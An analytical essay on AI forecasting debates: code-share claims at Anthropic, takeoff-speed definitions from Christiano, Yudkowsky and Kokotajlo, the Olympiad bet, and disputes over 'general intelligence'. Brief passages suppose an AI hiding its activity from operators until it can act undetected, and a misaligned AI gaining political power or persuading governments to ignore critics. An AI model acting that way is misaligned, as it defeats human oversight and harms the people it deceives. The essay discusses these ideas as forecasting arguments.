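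Other critics suspected marketing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing a week before. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". The listing is a good reason to check Anthropic's numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

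### Did Amodei's forecast come true?

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

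Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which appeared that month, argues that the forecast had failed. Its estimates for Anthropic show how much depends on what "the code" covers:

| What "the code" covers | Was AI writing 90% of it in October 2025? |
|---|---|
| Code merged by certain teams at Anthropic | Yes, on a minority of teams |
| All code at Anthropic that was any use, including scripts that ran only once | Perhaps; the share was probably nearer 90% than 50% |
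| All code merged at Anthropic | No, about 50% |

The forecast looks even worse if it was about all professional programming. In February 2026, METR estimated that about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other AI tools would add to that, but they would have to account for about another 86% of commits for the total to reach 90%.

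The argument over the forecast is therefore partly verbal. Amodei's clarification to Benioff is compatible with Redwood Research's estimates. But his phrase "absolutely true" was at best misleading, because most listeners would have taken him to mean merged code or something close to it. Redwood Research thought a reasonable version of the forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. In May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Anthropic reported that AI had written more than 80% of its merged code. It explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code.

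Some individuals had already passed 90%. In January 2026, Fortune quoted Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" as saying that AI now wrote 100% of their own code, though neither was describing a whole company.

### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. They looked at tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone on a task. These are their estimates for programmers who adopted all three:

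| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

The same programmers could report a 17-fold increase in code, a 180% increase in commits or a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline from one measure to the next to human bottlenecks. AI produces code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide when it's ready, so extra code is worth much less without extra human effort. Across four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

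These results don't show that AI raised useful output by only 30%. A release can contain more improvements than it used to, and the study could judge quality only from indirect signs like ratings and downloads. It also left out software that companies use internally, which would include much of Anthropic's.

Estimates of time saved have a similar problem. The engineer who supervised Claude's 800 fixes thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. The research group Epoch AI says of its own estimates that engineers without AI would have built less or something different, so the time they would have needed to produce the same code is only an upper limit on the time they saved. For much the same reason, METR asked programmers in a 2026 survey about the value of their work separately from its speed.

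For an AI company, the finished product that matters most to the takeoff debate is a better model. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, used a standard formula from economics to try to estimate how much eight times as much code would increase research output. If coding takes up a fraction β of a researcher's time, and the amount of code grows by a factor M while everything else stays the same, the researcher's output grows by a factor of M to the power β. With M = 8 and β = ½, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

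The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers added very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for AI being less help with the most important code, brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. Kwa's best guess was about 2.5.

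Research also depends on computing hardware, which doesn't increase just because researchers get more done. Using a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculated that AI would progress about 1.8 times as fast if researchers were 2.8 times as productive. That would fit with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, even though its engineers were merging several times as much code as before.

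## Does "slow takeoff" mean that AI progress is slow?

Christiano expected AI to help researchers more and more until progress became enormously fast, yet people usually call his view "slow takeoff". He gave the term its best-known definition in a 2018 essay, as a prediction about world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce in a year. He predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling begins. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling comes with no complete four-year doubling before it.

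This is a strange use of "slow". World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a calculation that makes the point more sharply. Suppose that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is just human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, total output in successive years might be:

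1 + 1/81, 1 + 1/27, 1 + 1/9, 1 + 1/3, 1 + 1, 1 + 3

The economy grows by 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100% in successive years. In the last year output goes from 2 to 4, the first time it doubles within a year. In the four years before that, it grows from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling, and a little growth in human output would make up the difference. So this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though AI goes from producing about 1% as much as people to three times as much in five years. In this model, AI output would have to more than roughly triple each year for the takeoff to be fast.

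### Sooner than what?

Christiano's essay has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", in which he wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact sooner. Two invented futures show how that could be true. The numbers are world output, starting from 100:

| End of year | "Slow" path | "Fast" path |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 105 | 103 |
| 2028 | 116 | 106 |
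| 2029 | 139 | 109 |
| 2030 | 180 | 113 |
| 2031 | 252 | 116 |
| 2032 | 505 | 119 |
| 2036 | Higher still | 134 |
| 2037 | Higher still | 1,344 |

On the slow path, output more than doubles in the four years to the end of 2031, then doubles again in 2032. On the fast path, growth stays at 3% until the end of 2036, when a new AI system appears and multiplies output by ten in a year. Output on the slow path grows 20% in 2029, eight years before growth rises above 3% on the fast path.

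But this depends on the dates. If the tenfold jump came in 2029 instead, the fast path would bring great change first, and it would still be fast by Christiano's definition, which doesn't involve dates.

Yudkowsky made much the same objection when he discussed the essay with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He called Christiano's phrasing "disingenuous", because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects of AI to come at a later date. The effects come earlier only relative to when superintelligence becomes possible, and people with different views of AI disagree about that date. In Yudkowsky's version of the graph, the slow line begins to rise shortly before the fast line peaks, and peaks later.

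This part of the dispute was verbal. Christiano meant that more would happen before superintelligence, and Yudkowsky meant that less would happen soon after 2021, so both could be right. Yudkowsky's complaint about the heading was still fair, since most readers would count from today.

Yudkowsky said he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, if an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days would count as the one-year doubling. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. So he and Christiano did disagree about what the definition describes, even if "slow" is a poor name for it.

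### Four questions in one word

People use "slow takeoff" to answer at least four different questions:

| Question | What "slow" suggests | What follows from Christiano's definition |
|---|---|---|
| When does takeoff start? | Not for a long time | Nothing |
| How long does it last? | Many years | At least four years of growth far above today's before output first doubles in one |
| Is it smooth, or does it jump? | Smooth | Output can't leap straight from ordinary growth to yearly doublings, but single inventions can still be sudden |
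| Does it happen in one project or across the economy? | Across the economy | The effects must spread widely, but one company could still supply the AI |

In 2008, Hanson thought the last question mattered most. Almost any combination of answers is possible. For example, a takeoff could start in 2060, last six months and pass smoothly through every level of ability, and people could reasonably call it slow, fast or neither.

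Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, assumed for a long time that a slow takeoff would take more calendar time. He thinks the confusion arose partly because Christiano happened to expect both that powerful AI was further off and that progress towards it would be smooth. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (Arnold, 2024), he wrote that the term had "wasted a ton of time" on the forum and asked people to stop using it. He worried most about policymakers, who might hear that takeoff will be slow and conclude that they have plenty of time.

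Arnold also guessed that a smooth takeoff would usually be quicker. If progress is smooth, AI helps develop better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody makes serious use of it for that until near the end. This is a prediction about AI, so someone could reject it and still agree with him about the word.

He suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". He would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous", but thought they had too many syllables to catch on. A poll under the post soon listed nine pairs, including "fast" and "slow".

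None of the replacements satisfied everyone. One reader cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI that was far better than people at everything, and pointed out that this could be very short in a smooth takeoff. Suppose training the first kind took 3 × 10³³ calculations and the second took 10³⁴. Developers might need decades to reach the first figure but only one more year to reach the second, just by using more hardware. Another reader thought that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" all still sounded as if ordinary people would have time to adjust. A third rejected pairs of words because "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. This reader preferred to name a starting point and an end point and estimate the time between them. Even Arnold's title was ambiguous, since someone else took "faster" to mean the steepness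 of the curve.

In an earlier exchange about a different post, a reader complained about "slow" and recommended "continuous" as perfectly clear. The post's author replied that "continuous" didn't cover everything, because takeoffs vary in both speed and smoothness. A takeoff could be continuous and very quick, or it could take a long time and proceed by jumps. The reader then realised that the time before takeoff begins also had to be distinguished from speed and smoothness.

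Arnold didn't say how many arguments the term had derailed, so we don't know how much time it wasted. But he was right that it misleads people, and "smooth" is better when the speaker means smoothness. "Smooth" doesn't help a policymaker who wants to know how long there is to prepare. For that, the third reader's suggestion of naming two events and giving the number of years between them seems best.

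### Is world output the right thing to measure?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, objects to Christiano's definition for a different reason. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), he argues that the important date is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and follow them after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them to happen at the same time.

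Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could easily come before the world economy speeds up. Speeding up the economy might mean designing and testing new robots, building factories and competing with established firms, and it would probably require AI that is cheaper than human workers. Gaining political power might require only one very clever system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. It might also be quicker, since Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. An AI with bad goals might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring the small group of people worried about it. Or rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so it never reached the market.

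He also offers a historical parallel. The Industrial Revolution is supposed to have begun in about 1760, and world output didn't take off until about 1850. But by 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Someone watching for a change in world output would have noticed it long after much of the world had lost its independence.

One reader replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.39% a year since 1500, compared with about 0.08% a year for the world between 1000 BC and AD 1000. The reader said the present-day equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with things getting clearly crazy during the second doubling. If Kokotajlo found that scenario typical, the reader added, it wasn't clear that they disagreed about anything. Kokotajlo found it plausible, but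 thought faster scenarios and ones in which output lagged further behind were also plausible. He conceded that his historical case was weaker than he had thought, and that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than the world's.

A person's forecast can also change with the measure of takeoff speed, even when their views about AI stay the same. Kokotajlo once gave a 70% chance of a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense, and said it would be more like 85% if "fast" meant what Christiano's definition implies.

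Kokotajlo argues convincingly against treating output as an alarm, but his argument doesn't make Christiano's prediction less meaningful. World output either will or won't double over four years before it doubles in one, and we would learn a lot from the result about how useful the earlier AI systems were.

### Continuous and still fast

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a model of takeoff in 2023 that measures what AI can do instead of how much the economy produces. In his model, takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the world's mental work, weighted by economic value, and ends when AI could do all of it. His middle estimate was that this would take about three years, and he gave roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than a year.

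In the model, progress speeds up without a sudden breakthrough. Developers buy more hardware and find more efficient ways to use it, and the resulting AI can do a larger share of tasks. Some of those tasks involve designing chips and improving AI software, so hardware and software both start to improve faster. AI can then do still more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Takeoff can be both smooth and fast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective computing power (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software) to do all mental work as to do 20% of it. If each of the four tenfold increases took a year, takeoff would last four years. But if AI's help made each increase take half as long as the one before, they would take 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, or less than two years in all. Every level of ability in between would still exist for a time.

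That takeoff would be continuous, but it might still be fast by Christiano's definition, since it could end before the economy had four years to double. Arguing that takeoff must be slow because technology improves continuously mixes up two of the four questions.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

Even without using the words "slow" and "fast", Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether weaker AI will transform the economy before anyone builds AI powerful enough to decide the future of the world.

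Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would change the world almost as much, so the world will already be changing rapidly when the better one arrives.

Yudkowsky granted that people can nearly always find a precursor if they look hard enough, but he called the second step invalid. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was nearly able to, but it produced almost no power. He said chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the machinery of a human brain but nothing like 10% of our effect on the world. He knew of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and ended up with 10% of its value.

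He also argued that a gradual change in ability could cause a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly better AI that could hide everything might act at once. He expected regulation to keep the earlier systems from having much economic effect. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but this would hardly matter if approval still took years.

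Christiano thought chimpanzees were a poor comparison because evolution didn't select for the ability to build power stations, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful. He agreed that a new project can leap ahead in a neglected field, and he thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, succeeded partly because a large laboratory had entered an area where individual programmers had set the standard. But he expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before the decisive system appeared, and by then the easy leaps would be gone. He argued that if some system could foom in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. For the same reason, he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. AI's abilities would then be doubling in about a year, and he saw no reason why AI should take over only once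 they doubled every ten seconds.

Yudkowsky replied that the trillions might be spent on the wrong projects. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of the world's spending on transport, and he argued that the decisive AI could likewise be an odd prototype "off to one side" of a huge industry.

Yudkowsky's examples show that the second step isn't a general law, but they don't show that AI will be an exception, and coding tools have since progressed more like Christiano described. In 2021, he predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before anything decisive happened. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI fit that prediction well. They are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had said that he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if it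 leapt forward in two. Christiano deserves more credit because he had made a definite prediction.

The two men had trouble finding other predictions to compare. Christiano realised that Yudkowsky thought someone could appear from nowhere with an AI that ended the world, but didn't expect anyone to do so with one that earned a fortune. Regulators could block the profitable AI but not the destructive one, which ruled out most bets about money. They did find that a year of 10% growth in world output would be informative. Christiano thought it very likely to happen before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky said he would accept it as a sign that Christiano's picture was coming true if AI had clearly caused it.

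### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a question they could settle within a few years. It was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would reach the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit. The IMO is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, and about 8% of them win gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as 8% or less and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his rule would usually be the sixth.

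Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting only credibility. Yudkowsky had given a 16% probability to an AI winning a medal and Christiano had given 8%, so if an AI won one, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If no AI won, the evidence would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. So someone who had trusted them equally would end up trusting Yudkowsky at most twice as much as Christiano. One reader thought even that was excessive, because neither man had thought much about the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind less.

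In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems reached the silver standard with 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages first, and the systems took two to three days. The next year, a version of Google's Gemini model read the problems in ordinary language and solved five of the six within the time limit, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The contest's own graders gave the model 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. OpenAI announced the same score for its own model, graded by former medallists. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed that an AI had succeeded, so Yudkowsky won.

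*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) describes the outcome as "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it (Problem 6). That is a reasonable defence of his view of mathematics, but Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the hardest problem, and Christiano lost on the question for which both had given one.

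Even this bet nearly led to a verbal dispute. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before that year's contest in July. Shortly before the result, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that if an AI succeeded only later in the year, it would mean they "just weren't predicting the same event". The medals in July made this difference irrelevant. Christiano also spelled out what "getting gold" would require. A company couldn't, for instance, adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. After the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly noted that students who might not reliably win bronze could reliably win gold if their team leader gave them extra days, let them work together or submitted only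 their best answers.

The result is much stronger evidence about when AI would become good at mathematics than about the shape of takeoff. Christiano had said in advance that it would have little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in AI that proves theorems and there was hardly any trend to extend. It had even less bearing on whether weaker AI would transform the economy, since Olympiad medals have almost no economic value. The medal also wasn't sudden, as it followed a silver the year before. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Gemini's performance mostly realised potential that earlier models already had. Given several tries, the best model available before the contest solved one of the 2025 problems and earned substantial partial credit on two more.

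Christiano nevertheless wrote in 2022 that if an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought a win would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on the steady scaling of AI systems. That inference looks weaker given how the medals were won, so a smaller increase would have been enough. OpenAI credited general-purpose training and letting the model think for longer, and said it had done very little work specific to the Olympiad.

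Christiano also offered a bet that would have tested his definition more directly. He would bet on rapid economic growth before the end of the world. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted the terms were "kind of unsatisfying", since Yudkowsky could collect only when the end of the world looked close.

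## Do people who argue over "general" intelligence and "true AI" disagree about machines?

Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle their Olympiad bet because the contest has rules for awarding a gold medal. Nobody has written such rules for "general intelligence", and in December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether it exists.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he complained that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which we play badly compared with machines because we can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves.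 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He called brains "extremely general" and said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary".

He was right about the exchange itself, but he and Hassabis also disagree about how to build human-level AI, and they would still disagree about that if they used the same vocabulary.

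### Two meanings of "general"

Hassabis explained that a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data (general₁). He was thinking of the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and he said that both brains and current AI models come close to being one. LeCun had a stricter standard, which required a system to be efficient across most tasks with limited resources (general₂).

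It's easy to be general₁. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand. An old home computer with unlimited storage could, in principle, learn any computable rule by trying out every possible program until one fitted the data. Nobody would call that computer intelligent, since it might need longer than the age of the universe to learn something simple. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar point in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy blog. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, but it usually runs much more slowly, and this could well make it less intelligent. (Computer scientists call such a machine "universal", so Hassabis had explained general intelligence with the standard example of universality.)

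Nothing can be general₂ if "most tasks" means most of the tasks that are mathematically possible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible pictures made of 1,000 dots that are each black or white. A yes-or-no task gives one answer for each picture, so there are 2 to the power of 10³⁰¹ possible tasks. Describing every connection in a human brain might take 10¹⁶ bits, which allows for at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ different brains. Even if each of those brains could do a trillion of the tasks, all of them together could do only a tiny fraction of the total. The same is true of any computer we could build.

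Nearly all of those tasks are worthless, though, because their answers follow no pattern. People are good at only a tiny share of possible tasks, but that share includes many of the ones we care about. Hassabis used LeCun's own example to make this point, arguing that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess, but it's amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

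Without the word "general", LeCun and Hassabis can agree about all of this. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and LeCun could accept that people can learn an enormous variety of things. Their dispute over whether human intelligence is general was therefore verbal, or nearly so.

Columbia Engineering quotes LeCun at an earlier talk as saying of AGI, "I hate that term," and adding that the only problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine. In Paris, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that Meta instead called its goal Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which the staff pronounced like the French word for "friend". By February 2026 he had another replacement. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes aiming for AI that can learn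 to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and fill the gaps in our abilities. This is clearer than "general" in one respect, since it covers what a system can learn and not only what it can already do. But two people could still disagree about whether a machine met the definition because they disagreed about which tasks are important.

### What still divides LeCun and Hassabis

Hassabis and LeCun both spoke at Davos a month after their exchange. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis thought current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, which he put five to ten years away. He thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs, and that the missing abilities included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, and better long-term memory and planning. LeCun said that large language models would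 never reach human-level intelligence and that reaching it would take a completely different approach.

So neither man expected the language models of January 2026 to get there just by being made larger. Hassabis expected to build on them, but LeCun had founded a company, AMI Labs, to replace them. LeCun wants to train systems on video until they have a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next and what an action will cause. He argues that planning requires such predictions and that systems can't learn to make them from text alone.

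He hasn't softened this view as language models have improved. In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he still considered them a dead end. In October he gave a talk in Seoul, covered in Chinese by 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). There he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, and said this was because sequences in those subjects are predictable. He said most of the physical world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere and in all conditions.

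This disagreement is substantive, and companies are spending enormous sums on one side of it. But it could easily become verbal later, because the term "language model" is getting vaguer. Developers already train the models behind chatbots on images and sound as well as text. Suppose that in 2032 a descendant of Google's Gemini, trained on a great deal of video, can do everything a person can. Hassabis could say that language models had led to human-level AI, while LeCun could credit the world model inside the system. It would be better for them to agree now on a training method and an ability to argue about, such as whether a system trained almost entirely on text and checkable problems can learn to control an unfamiliar robot in an afternoon.

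### Is AGI already here?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. According to Johnson, who writes for their university, they look for breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They don't require a system to be perfect or to master everything, since no person meets that standard. Nor do they require it to think as humans do or to exceed us.

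They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is roughly what a machine would need to pass the Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a human in a typed conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning Olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two. AI systems have since proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, so the third tier looks much closer than it did in February.

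Their conclusion doesn't contradict LeCun's. As Easwaran noticed, they mention the view that not even humans have general intelligence, and set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Chen also put the conclusion conditionally, saying that if individual humans have general intelligence, then current language models do too. LeCun could accept that conditional and still deny that either humans or language models have general intelligence.

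The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that good answers don't prove intelligence. In principle, a big enough look-up table could hold a conversation by finding a stored reply to everything anyone had typed so far. The table wouldn't be intelligent, though the people who filled it in might be. Such a table would be impossible to build, because with 30 characters to choose from there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that intelligence isn't just a matter of output. When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him that a system very unlike us was intelligent, he said that output alone could not.

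If we ban the word "intelligent", it's hard to find a fact about language models that Maudlin and Chen's group disagree about. Maudlin grants that the models' outputs are generally good, if uneven, and Chen's group grants that the models work in an "alien" way. Maudlin thinks "intelligence" refers to what we do when we think, while Chen's group thinks it refers to an ability that something very different from us might share. This may be part of a wider split. Mitchell (2024) argues in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that many AI practitioners view intelligence very differently from people who study human and animal minds.

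But Maudlin also makes a point about evidence that would still hold under the ban, because it is a testable claim about performance. He compares judging intelligence with judging fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not if you know that someone has stocked the shop with convincing fakes. Likewise, when a person passes a bar examination, we can infer a lot about what else they can do, because we know what people who pass are usually like. We have less experience with machines that pass, so the same score is weaker evidence of how a machine would cope with a client.

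Other critics in the same discussion raised facts that Chen's group had already conceded. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher, stressed that a child learns to speak from far less language than a model needs. Chen's group replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one. This is a fair answer if general intelligence means what a system can do today, but not if it includes how quickly the system could pick up a new job. Hassabis included learning speed in his list of what was missing. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require a system to form its own goals. Chen's group accepted that the models of the time didn't do so unprompted, but compared them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked.

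The best objection concerns the group's own wording. They begin by describing general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics say that some of those tasks require a body, the group calls this an anthropocentric bias and asks us to imagine a bodiless alien that communicates by radio. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition was about humans from the start. The alien might be intelligent, but it wouldn't have AGI on that definition if controlling a body is one of the tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, similarly complains that the group slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". (An argument whose key word shifts like this can fail even when each step looks sound.)

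These are the main things that people in the two disputes have required, with their own verdicts where they gave them:

| What the speaker requires | Do people have it? | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Could learn anything computable, with unlimited time, memory and data (Hassabis, December 2025) | Roughly | Roughly |
| Efficient at most possible tasks with limited resources (LeCun) | No | No |
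| Broad ability with real depth, as in an individual person (Chen's group) | Yes | Yes |
| Every mental ability humans have, including the highest creativity (Hassabis, January 2026) | Only collectively | Not as of that month |
| Good answers, produced in something like our way (Maudlin) | Yes | No |

A person could accept every row. The question "Is AGI here?" has no answer until someone chooses one.

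### Who moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. In one forum discussion, a participant complained that people keep abandoning old definitions and raising the standard because they don't want to admit that AGI has already happened and that a weak superintelligence exists. The person who replied agreed about AGI and about everything current models could do, but wouldn't call Claude a superintelligence because the word suggested something beyond the reach of any individual human. This person put the difference down to "just holding different definitions", a diagnosis few participants in these arguments reach so quickly.

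Changing a test for intelligence is sometimes fair. People choose tests because they expect a machine that passes to have other abilities as well. If a machine passes without having those abilities, the test was a poor guide, and it's reasonable to look for a better one. The change is unfair when someone said in advance that passing would be enough and then changed their mind only because a machine had passed.

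Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, compared the Turing test to a driving test. If Alice fails, she isn't a safe driver, but she may pass and still be unsafe. In 2015 he bet that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, by 16 July 2018, and he won. Floridi (2022) wrote in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* that no AI had ever passed the test and that programs were still failing with tricks from the 1960s. In March 2025, as Johnson reports, researchers in San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real humans. Floridi doesn't have to conclude that GPT-4.5 was intelligent, since he had always said that passing wasn't enough. But he can no longer use the machines' failure as evidence that nothing much is coming, as he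 did before.

People can also define AGI more loosely, which makes it easier to reach. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in December 2025 that "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028, by which, according to The Decoder, he meant agents able to handle many human cognitive tasks. A month later Hassabis, who runs the same company, said that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought we were already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. If agents can do most office work in 2028, Legg can say that his forecast came true and Hassabis can say that AGI is still years away, even if they agree about what every agent can do.

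The best way to keep people from changing the standard later is to write down the test first, as Christiano did when he specified what would count as an AI winning gold.

### What "true" does in "true AI"

"True" is much harder to define than "general", whose meanings people can at least count. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi called true AI "utterly implausible". He meant "the real thing, not Siri in your iPhone", and his examples were film characters such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and C-3PO in *Star Wars*. In the 2022 version he lists AGI, Strong AI, Full AI and Universal AI as other names for it.

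We can't tell from these examples what a machine would have to do to count as true AI. HAL can talk, plan, play chess and read lips, and it kills most of the crew. If someone built a machine that did all this, a sceptic could still say that it was only processing data and wasn't true AI. The philosopher Antony Flew described the same move in an argument about Scotsmen. A man insists that no Scotsman would commit a certain crime, learns that one has, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would. No crime report can then prove him wrong, but he no longer tells us anything about what people in Scotland do.

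Floridi sometimes writes as if no performance, however good, would count as a step towards true AI. He says that current technology has "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and that adding more zeros will never give you anything else. He compares AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, to a pair of knives that sharpen each other. On this view, a machine can outperform us at task after task and still be "no cleverer than a toaster".

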